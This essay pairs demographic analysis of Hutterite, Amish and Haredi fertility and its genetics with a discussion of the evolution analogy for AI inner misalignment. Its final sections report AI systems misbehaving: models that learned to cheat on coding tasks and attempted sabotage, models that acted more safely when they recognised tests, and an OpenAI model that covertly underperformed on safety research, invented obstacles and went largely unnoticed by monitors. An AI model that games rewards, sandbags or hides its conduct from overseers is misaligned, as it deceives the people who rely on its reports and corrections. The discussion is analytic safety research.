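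Hutterite fertility fell within one or two generations. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that birth rates began to decline in the 1960s and had fallen to 4.8 children per woman by 1990. A directory for 2024 lists 58,392 Hutterites in 544 colonies, compared with an estimated 47,092 to 55,352 people in 483 colonies in 2009. Even the lower 2009 estimate implies a doubling time of 48 years, and the higher one implies nearly 200.

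Later marriage explains part of the fall in family size. Laing (1980), in *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate*, estimated that women's average age at marriage rose from 22.0 among North American Hutterites in 1950 to 24.9 among Alberta Hutterites in 1971. The share of women over 30 who had never married rose from 5.4 to 14.8 percent. But if couples have a child every two years, those who marry three years later would have only one or two fewer children, and family size fell by more than five.

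Most of the rest of the decline probably came from couples who stopped having children earlier. Sato (1994), in *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, used a church book to follow women in one branch of the Hutterites. The decline began with women born from 1931 to 1935 and came mainly from fewer births to married women aged 30 and over. Couples deliberately limiting their families would produce this pattern, although Sato left the cause open.

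Difficulty getting land could have given couples a reason to stop having children. When a colony approaches 150 people, about half of them leave to start a new colony on another farm. At the 1950 growth rate, a colony of 75 would reach 150 in 17 years. From 1942, Alberta restricted Hutterite land purchases, and from 1947 a new colony could buy at most 6,400 acres and had to be at least 60 km from existing ones, according to the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren*. The law alone is unlikely to have lowered birth rates, because married women born from 1926 to 1930, who had most of their children after it took effect, had the highest birth rates in Sato's records. Mechanised farming may have added to the pressure by reducing the number of workers a colony needed. In Anabaptist World, Steven Nolt, the director of the Young Center, suggests that housing is also an obstacle, because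 colonies build to a fairly standard plan and a family can't simply add a room as the Amish do.

### Kaufmann's argument for religious growth

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that groups like these will eventually halt the decline of religion. Secular people in rich countries have too few children to replace themselves. Religious people have more, and the strictest have the most. Strict groups also keep their children in the faith by living apart, with their own schools and marriage markets, so they can grow without persuading anyone to join. Secular populations have to keep recruiting from religious families to maintain their numbers.

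Israel is his strongest example. Haredim make up 18 percent of Israeli Jews but a smaller share of the adults, because 57 percent of Haredim are under 20. If they are 14 percent of Jewish women of childbearing age, they raise the Jewish average from 2.2 children per woman to about 2.8. The Amish are only about one in 800 Americans, so their large families add just 0.005 or so to the national average.

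One argument against Kaufmann is that people change their level of observance. The Taub Center (2020), an Israeli research institute, compared first-grade enrolment with the number expected from births, then followed pupils up to eighth grade. Secular schools gained more pupils than expected, while state-religious and Haredi schools both lost some. The Taub Center concludes that projections based on fertility alone substantially overestimate the future religious population. Arenberg and colleagues point out that in the United States, the religious share of the population fell even though religious women had larger families.

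Despite both objections, the Haredim are unlikely to stop growing soon. If 13.3 percent leave, fertility would have to fall to about 2.4 children per woman before the community stopped replacing itself. Fertility has recently fallen by about one child per woman every 18 years, and at that pace it would take more than 70 years to reach 2.4. Kaufmann's argument is persuasive for closed communities over the next few decades, but much less so for religious people in general. The Hutterites are the strongest evidence against extending it further, because their family size halved even though they remained strict, rural and largely closed to outsiders.

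### An extrapolation for the Amish

If family size and retention stay constant, the size of the Amish population after n generations is

population now × (children per woman × share who stay / 2.1)ⁿ

With six children and 85 percent retention, each generation is 2.43 times as large as the last. At 30 years per generation, the population doubles every 23 years, close to the 22-year doubling time observed since 2017. The table gives the population in millions after five generations, in 2176.

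| Children per woman | 75% stay | 85% stay | 95% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.0 | 35.6 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

One child fewer per woman reduces the central result from 35.6 million to 14.3 million, and ten percentage points less retention reduces it to 19.0 million. Because the formula multiplies family size by retention, lowering either by a tenth reduces the result by 41 percent after five generations. The figures in the lower rows are somewhat too low, since a population with so many young people would keep growing quickly for a while after family size fell.

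A similar calculation for the Hutterites would have been wrong. In 1950 their births exceeded their deaths by 41.5 per thousand people a year. At that rate they would have numbered about 173,000 in 2024, three times the actual figure. A forecaster could not have foreseen the slowdown from the Hutterite records of 1950, because married women's birth rates had been rising for decades. Each Amish family can buy its own land or take up a trade, so the Amish may avoid some of the pressures that Hutterite colonies faced. But the signs of birth control in less strict groups make the top row of the table doubtful as a 150-year forecast.

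### Is the growth genetic?

Family size in these communities has changed too fast for genes to be the main cause. Haredi fertility rose by 2.5 children between 1955 and 2003, a span of about 1.6 generations. With a heritability of 0.3 and the selection differential of one child that Collins and Page assume, selection would have added about 0.5 children. Hutterite fertility fell, whereas selection would have raised it.

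Inherited differences in fertility within the communities also seem modest. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites a study of Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879. The correlation between their number of children and the size of the family they grew up in was 0.09 for wives and 0.07 for husbands. Even if genes explained all of this resemblance, heritability would be below 0.2, because it would be twice the correlation.

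These couples did not use birth control, so selection would have favoured having children early and high fecundity, as on Île aux Coudres, more than a desire for children. That could change if the Amish adopt contraception and their norms leave couples free to differ in how many children they have.

Genes could still affect fertility by making people more or less religious. The economist Robert Rowthorn proposed a model of this in *Religion, Fertility and Genes* (2011). In the model, culture alone determines family size, and religious people have more children. A gene variant that makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious spreads because they more often end up in the group with large families. Rowthorn calls this cultural hitch-hiking.

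A simplified example shows why leaving does not stop the process. Suppose religious women have 1.5 daughters each and secular women have one, and that daughters inherit the variant from their mothers. Among the daughters of religious women, 80 percent of carriers stay religious but only 60 percent of non-carriers do, and no secular women become religious. The number of religious carriers then grows by 20 percent per generation (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). The number of religious non-carriers shrinks by 10 percent (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), while secular lineages only replace themselves.

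If 10 percent of people are religious at first and half of each group carries the variant, then after ten generations 63 percent of the population carries it and 18 percent is religious. After twenty generations, those shares are 88 percent and 33 percent. Eventually nearly everyone is a carrier, but 60 percent of people are secular because carriers who leave religion take the variant with them. A society could become genetically more inclined toward religion while most of its members were secular.

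Rowthorn's result requires the difference in family size to last and religious people to marry mainly each other. The Amish and Haredim do marry mainly within their own communities, but 300 years is a long time for a difference in family size to last. The Hutterites lost much of their fertility advantage in about 40 years. Twin studies find that genes influence how religious adults are, but these genes may have little to do with whether someone raised in a closed community leaves it. None of the 43 regions of the genome that Mathieson and colleagues linked to family size reached significance in a scan for church attendance.

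### What founders and leavers do to the gene pool

When a small group grows into a large one, its founders' variants become common whether or not they affect fertility. Geneticists call the resulting difference from the wider population a founder effect. Suppose a variant that affects only the shape of the ear has a frequency of 30 percent among the Amish and 10 percent among other Americans. If the Amish grew to a tenth of the population, the variant's national frequency would rise to 12 percent, and researchers who scanned genomes without correcting for Amish ancestry could mistake it for a variant that increases fertility.

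Founders can also pass on variants that make it harder to have children. *Inbreeding effects on fertility in humans* compared Hutterite women by how closely their parents were related. The most inbred women took longer to become pregnant and had longer gaps between births, probably because they had inherited two copies of harmful recessive variants. Among women born after 1920, however, the most inbred had as many children as the others, apparently because they kept having children after more fecund women had stopped. When women compensate in this way, selection against the harmful variants is weak, so the variants may persist even in the Hutterites, one of the most fertile populations on record.

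Leaving could change the gene pool more systematically. If the 15 percent of young people least inclined to stay leave, the average inclination to stay among the rest is 0.27 standard deviations above their generation's average. If this inclination has a heritability of 0.3, their children's average would rise by 0.08 standard deviations. After five generations, the share who leave would fall from 15 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, if nothing else changed. People who want small families may also be more likely to leave, in which case genes for wanting many children would gradually become more common in the community.

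People who leave would also spread the community's genes to the rest of the population. In the central extrapolation for the Amish, the people who leave over five generations and their descendants would number about 10.6 million if their families only replaced themselves. That is nearly a quarter of all the descendants of today's Amish.

The Haredi data show little sign of steady genetic sorting. The share who left was lower among people born in the two decades after 1960 than among those born around 1960, then rose again among those born later. Anisman, head of research at Out for Change, attributes the earlier fall to the community's growing insularity from the 1970s. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that leaving was rarest and joining most common among those born in the 1970s, who were in their twenties when the community was doing well economically and politically, before the subsidy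 cuts of 2003. People who joined as adults make up about 15 percent of the Haredi population and bring in genes from outside.

No published study appears to have compared the DNA of people who left any of these communities with that of relatives who stayed. Siblings would make the best comparison. If those who stayed had higher polygenic scores for religiousness or number of children than those who left, selective leaving would be changing the gene pool. Because at least 85 percent of Amish children stay, a study would need many large families to find enough pairs of siblings in which one left and one stayed, but large families are common in these communities.

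## What the speed of correction implies for the comparison with AI training

Selection favours larger families today, but researchers have not found a population in which genetic change has brought a low birth rate back to replacement. Writers on AI safety use this mismatch between what selection favours and what people do as a warning about AI. The strength of the warning depends on whether the mismatch will last and why selection corrects it so slowly.

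### The argument from evolution

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it by hand. They choose a measure of success and run an algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, that adjusts the system's billions of internal numbers, called weights, in small steps to improve its score. Natural selection similarly shaped people according to their inclusive genetic fitness, yet few people care how many copies of their genes exist. By analogy, training could produce a system that pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded, which researchers call inner misalignment.

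*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. It distinguishes systems that follow fixed rules from systems that search for ways to reach a goal. A plant only follows rules that selection has favoured, but a person can also make plans, and so do things that selection never tested, such as building a computer or deciding not to have children. If the plans serve a goal other than fitness, being good at planning can lower a person's fitness.

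Hubinger and colleagues' simplest AI example is a program that learns to find doors in mazes. Every door in training is red, so a program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first still finds the door, while the second heads just as skilfully for a red object. In a footnote, they warn that the comparison with evolution will not stand up to intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

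Nate Soares made a more alarming version of the argument in a 2022 essay on what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between the AI writer Jacob Cannell and a critic, quotes the essay at length. Soares argues that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not yet reason about gene copies. When humans became able to reason that way, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

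Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that AI developers play the role of natural selection rather than of an engineer designing a machine from first principles. They guess that AI systems will acquire many shallow drives, a little like a squirrel's, and that a superintelligence may inherit messy goals from them.

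Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that natural selection and AI training are alike in detail. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also in the supplement, points out that AI systems learn from human text and artificial tasks, whereas humans evolved in groups of hunter-gatherers who had to cooperate, compete and find mates. Yudkowsky and Soares think love and friendship depended on those conditions, so they see the differences as a further reason for concern.

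### Is low fertility only a lag?

Selection on fertility is still under way, though these versions of the argument treat low fertility as the result of a finished process. People who use contraception to avoid having children leave no descendants, so future generations will descend disproportionately from people who have large families despite contraception. In a thousand years, today's low birth rates might look like a brief delay. One commenter on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) calls natural selection error-correcting for this reason, and suggests that people might come to love having children more than they enjoy sex.

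Cannell denies that there is much error to correct. By his estimate, humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape, so the evolution of intelligence greatly increased the number of human gene copies. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he argues, there should be ruins of extinct intelligent species, and nobody has found any. He adds that a few people pursue fitness quite directly, such as men who go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation. Their genes would spread if everyone else's drives failed.

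Katja Grace (2023), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, reaches a similar conclusion by defining natural selection more broadly, as favouring whatever tends to exist and go on existing, whether or not it consists of genes. Humanity has a fair chance of spreading to other galaxies, which would be a remarkable success by that standard.

But a large population is weak evidence about what people's drives lead to now, because it reflects births and deaths over a long past. At Europe's current rate of 1.4 children per woman, each generation is a third smaller than the one before. If the whole world had that rate for ten generations, today's 8 billion people would shrink to about 140 million. Humans would still far outnumber the other great apes after 300 years of below-replacement fertility.

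Selection acts on each variant's share of the next generation, so it does not favour large numbers as such, either. Another commenter on Cannell's essay describes a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring but lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads. Suppose that people start with two children each, that carriers have 0.2 more than non-carriers, and that everyone's number falls by 0.4 by the time all carry the gene. Carriers always have more children than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone, even though average family size falls to 1.8, which is a failure by Cannell's measure.

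Survival is also poor evidence of what a creature wants because, as one of Grace's readers points out, surviving and spreading through the galaxy would help with almost any goal. Cannell's critic argues similarly that people built technology for their own reasons, and that the power it gave them has increased the number of human gene copies for now. People's free choices are better evidence of what they want, and in rich countries most people choose small families.

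That leaves the possibility that the mismatch is real but temporary. The critic in the dialogue accepts that selection would eventually make people pursue fitness more strategically, and that this may already be happening. But the environment has changed much faster than genes. Selection alone would need between 50 and about 700 years to bring European fertility back to replacement, and the environment may change several more times before selection can offset one change.

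Much of the sorting visible today, such as the growth of the Amish and the Haredim, is also mainly cultural. Such growth can fade within a generation or two, as it did among the Hutterites, and counting it as selection correcting human drives would be a mistake.

### A better proxy is still a proxy

Even full re-adaptation would not make people want to spread their genes. In Britain and the United States, selection now favours variants associated with early births and lower earning power, neither of which is a desire to spread one's genes. A stronger love of babies would come closer. But donating to a sperm bank would not satisfy a man who longs to raise a family, although it would spread his genes with far less effort. A couple with the same longing might adopt, and future technology may offer substitutes for children that nobody has thought of yet.

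Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines beings who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and eat only because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce. Selection could not easily have produced such beings, because working out how each meal affects one's descendants takes a large brain and is prone to error, whereas hunger works immediately and without any such reasoning.

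Re-adaptation would therefore raise birth rates without making reproductive success people's goal, and the next change in the environment could lower them again. The objection from ongoing selection may be right that low fertility is temporary, but it does not show that selection produces creatures who pursue what it selects for.

### Does selection have a target?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, rejects the premise that selection optimized humans for fitness. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, not what selection is for. He imagines someone breeding moths for pale colour, starting with the pale version of a gene at a frequency of 60 percent. The breeder breeds from all the moths with two pale copies, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none, which raises the frequency to 67.5 percent. Each pale copy among the parents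 leaves 45 copies in the next generation, compared with 32.5 for each dark copy. Those numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, but the breeder chose moths for their colour without thinking about fitness.

In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale ones did better again when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that humans still mostly pursue what selection favoured in their ancestors, including sex and care for offspring, and value many other things because selection favoured those too. He would expect an AI system trained consistently toward one thing to stick to it more reliably than humans stick to having children.

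He also doubts that contraception was a complete break with the past. Foragers limited their families by infanticide and neglect, and had fewer children than farmers, for whom children were useful workers. The preference for small families in rich societies may therefore be an old response to circumstances rather than a malfunction.

Estonian men provide a human parallel to the moths. Selection on their schooling reversed within a few decades, but it acted through the number of children they had both before and after the reversal.

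A detailed reply to Sotala's post compares moths selected by a breeder with moths selected by birds. The breeder picks a colour, and that choice determines the moths' fitness. When birds do the selecting, whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce spreads, so survival and reproduction describe the target of selection better than any colour does.

According to the same reply, the argument from evolution needs only drives that once led to offspring and now do so less reliably, not a single, constant target. Drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death can lead to entirely new behaviour when circumstances change, because they leave the method open, whereas the urge to breathe specifies behaviour closely. People feared disease throughout history, for example, but only recently could anyone try to eradicate smallpox, and an outside observer might have thought that humans had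 suddenly acquired a new drive.

In the exchange that followed, Sotala accepted the modest version of the argument, that a goal that suits one setting may lead to different results in another, regardless of what the process that produced it was selecting for. He rejected the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect AI behaviour to change beyond recognition. People today can still understand the motives of characters in Homer, and in a 2022 survey he cited, 78 percent of respondents had children or wanted them.

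The fertility evidence supports the modest version but does not settle the stronger one, because the size of the shortfall depends on the standard used to measure it. Most Europeans still have children, which suggests the old drives are intact. But a couple who could raise six children and have only one give up most of the fitness available to them. An AI system that served human interests to the same degree might seem broadly friendly while neglecting most of what people wanted from it.

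### How directly training shapes behaviour

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that selection and training act on different things. Selection shapes the genes that build a brain and the innate rewards that guide its learning, but it does not correct what that brain goes on to learn, such as a preference for travel over children. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection makes one small update per generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce an AI system's behaviour.

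Pope also denies that modern humans resemble a system that finished training in one environment and then moved to another. A woman who takes the pill today has been learning since birth in a world with contraception, universities and paid careers. He would call her and her distant ancestors two separate training runs of the same design. The difference in their behaviour is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how one trained system will behave in a new situation.

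This is a good objection to the simplest form of the analogy, but there is still a mismatch in the drives that guided the woman's learning. She inherited them, and selection shaped them in environments where they usually led to children. A closer comparison is with developers who write the reward rules for an AI system, start it learning in a world unlike the one they had in mind, and never check on it. Pope argues that no sane developer would work this way.

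The difference he describes also explains much of the slowness of re-adaptation. Selection can only change, very slightly, the mix of inherited tendencies with which the next generation starts. It doesn't change the decisions of a woman who is already 30, and the next generation grows up in a changed culture. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The exact number means little because nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with a genetic one, but the fall in birth rates clearly shows that culture changes faster.

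Pope accepts that AI abilities could still advance abruptly if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data, though he expects alignment methods to mostly keep working. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that, on Pope's account, these same mechanisms produced the leap in human abilities. If so, an AI system's circumstances could change much faster between rounds of correction than they do now.

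*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticises their comparison of AI training with natural selection and proposes selective breeding as a closer match. A dog breeder who wants gentle dogs can select for gentleness directly, watch the results and change the criterion next year, much as AI developers can. This makes a mismatch between the breeder's aim and the dog's behaviour less likely. It can still happen because the breeder can select only on behaviour they see, and a dog that is gentle in the kennel may still chase sheep.

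### How much one case can prove

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has asked how much evidence the human case adds. People chose it as an example because the mismatch was already obvious. Hubinger and colleagues used it to show that an optimizer can produce something that pursues a goal other than the one it was selected for, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Researchers also no longer need evolution to show that it can happen. In one experiment, they trained a program to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the program still went to the corner.

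The measured speed of re-adaptation does not apply to AI. It depends on the length of a human generation, how heritable family size is and how much family sizes vary, and none of these quantities has a counterpart of similar size in gradient descent. A figure such as 150 years for fertility to return to replacement level therefore cannot be used to predict how long it takes to retrain a model. The human case is more useful for showing what an optimizer needs to correct a drive that no longer produces the outcome it was selected for.

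### When an optimizer corrects a diverged proxy

Correction has four requirements. The optimizer must keep running, the error must lower the score being optimized, there must be variation to act on, and the optimizer must correct errors faster than the environment creates new ones. The table applies these requirements to human fertility, an AI model in training, and a deployed AI model whose weights no longer change.

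| Requirement | Human fertility | Model in training | Deployed model, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer keeps running | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error lowers the score | Yes, but only relative to other people | Only if training includes situations that reveal it | No score reaches the weights |
| Usable variation | Yes, but modest | Usually | None |
| Correction outpaces change | Not so far | Often | No |

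Selection on family size continues as long as some people have more children than others for partly genetic reasons. It is also hard to cheat, because someone with one child cannot pass on as many gene copies as someone with six just by appearing fertile. AI training is easier to cheat, because developers reward what a human grader or a program can check, and a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task.

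But selection does not respond when every family shrinks by the same proportion, because relative fitness stays the same. A population could keep shrinking while selection continued to favor traits that raise relative fitness.

Training misses different kinds of errors. In the maze example, a million more training steps with red doors would not help, because a program that seeks red things loses no reward. Mazes with blue doors would expose the error. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands what its training rewards and behaves accordingly only as a means to some other goal. Such a system would score well throughout training, and nothing would push its goal to change.

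A lack of variation limits selection more than it limits training. Genes account for only part of the differences in family size, and selection can work only with variants that already exist or arise by chance. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, has a similar limitation. If the maze program never goes near a blue door, there is no success to reward. Developers can get around this by training the model on examples of the right behaviour, but selection has no equivalent.

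The requirement that correction outpace change is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an optimizer removes a tenth of the remaining error in each round, while the environment adds 0.05 children's worth of new error. The error stops shrinking when the two are equal:

lasting error = new error per round / share removed per round = 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5

An optimizer can therefore leave a permanent gap even if it never stops, in this case one as large as the ten women's shortfall from replacement. In Collins and Page's projection, selection instead adds a fixed amount to fertility in each generation. The gap then closes completely if the environment lowers fertility by less than that amount per generation, and keeps widening if it lowers fertility by more, as it has since the 1960s.

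In AI training, rounds are short and developers control most of the environment. If each step removed 1 percent of an error, less than 1 percent of it would remain after 500 steps, which can take hours or days. Five hundred human generations take 15,000 years. Developers can also stop adding new tasks until the model handles the old ones well, whereas nobody can stop society from changing while human genes adapt. Slow human re-adaptation is therefore no reason to expect slow correction in training, where the greater danger is an error that never affects the score.

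A deployed model with fixed weights meets none of the requirements by itself. As Hubinger and colleagues note, a system's actions no longer depend on the training objective once training is over. Users may complain about a fault, and instructions may work around it, but the learned disposition stays the same. Selection cannot change a living person's genes either, so in both cases any change has to come in the next generation or the next version of the model.

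Developers can produce that next version within months, so a fault in the deployed model lasts only until they notice it and retrain. The comparison with humans becomes more worrying if they do not get the chance. Cannell is optimistic because individual failures average out in large populations. He accepts that this would no longer apply if a single AI system suddenly took over the world, which he compares to one medieval person acquiring powerful magic. He estimates a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of human genetic fitness, and considers the remaining risk of disaster high.

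### What further training does to unwanted behaviour

Experiments on language models test these requirements more directly than human history can, and in some of them very little training was enough to correct a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI models that had been trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

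This correction was quick, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had created the fault themselves through brief training, knew what it looked like, and could detect it reliably. A disposition that a model acquires gradually over a long training run, without anyone noticing, might be harder to find and remove.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a less artificial fault. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore be absent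 when a model believes the situation is real. Selection on fertility does not have this problem, because people do not have more children in response to being studied.

In other experiments the behaviour disappeared in some contexts and persisted in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, which the tasks had not called for.

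The researchers then applied standard safety training, using prompts like those in an ordinary chat. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. This is the red-door problem on a larger scale. The safety training covered only conversations, so misbehaviour in agentic work did not lower the score.

More varied safety training was effective, as the comparison with the maze would suggest, and so was preventing the cheating. More surprisingly, the wider misbehaviour also did not develop when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, even though the model still learned to cheat. What a model learns from a reward apparently depends on how the situation is described to it, as well as on which actions earn the reward. Selection has no equivalent, because a gene variant spreads in the same way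 whatever its carriers believe about their reasons for having children.

Training can also make an unwanted disposition stronger. OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as AI capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

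The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it is unclear whether training rewarded the behaviour directly or strengthened something else that produced it. The case does show that more training does not always bring a model closer to what its developers want. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so penalties based on what they caught would have done little to correct it.

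It was also unclear what a correction should aim for. The poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Training that raised the completion rate would have closed the measured gap by making the model do work that it perhaps should have refused. The concealment needed correcting, but a score based on completed items does not measure it.
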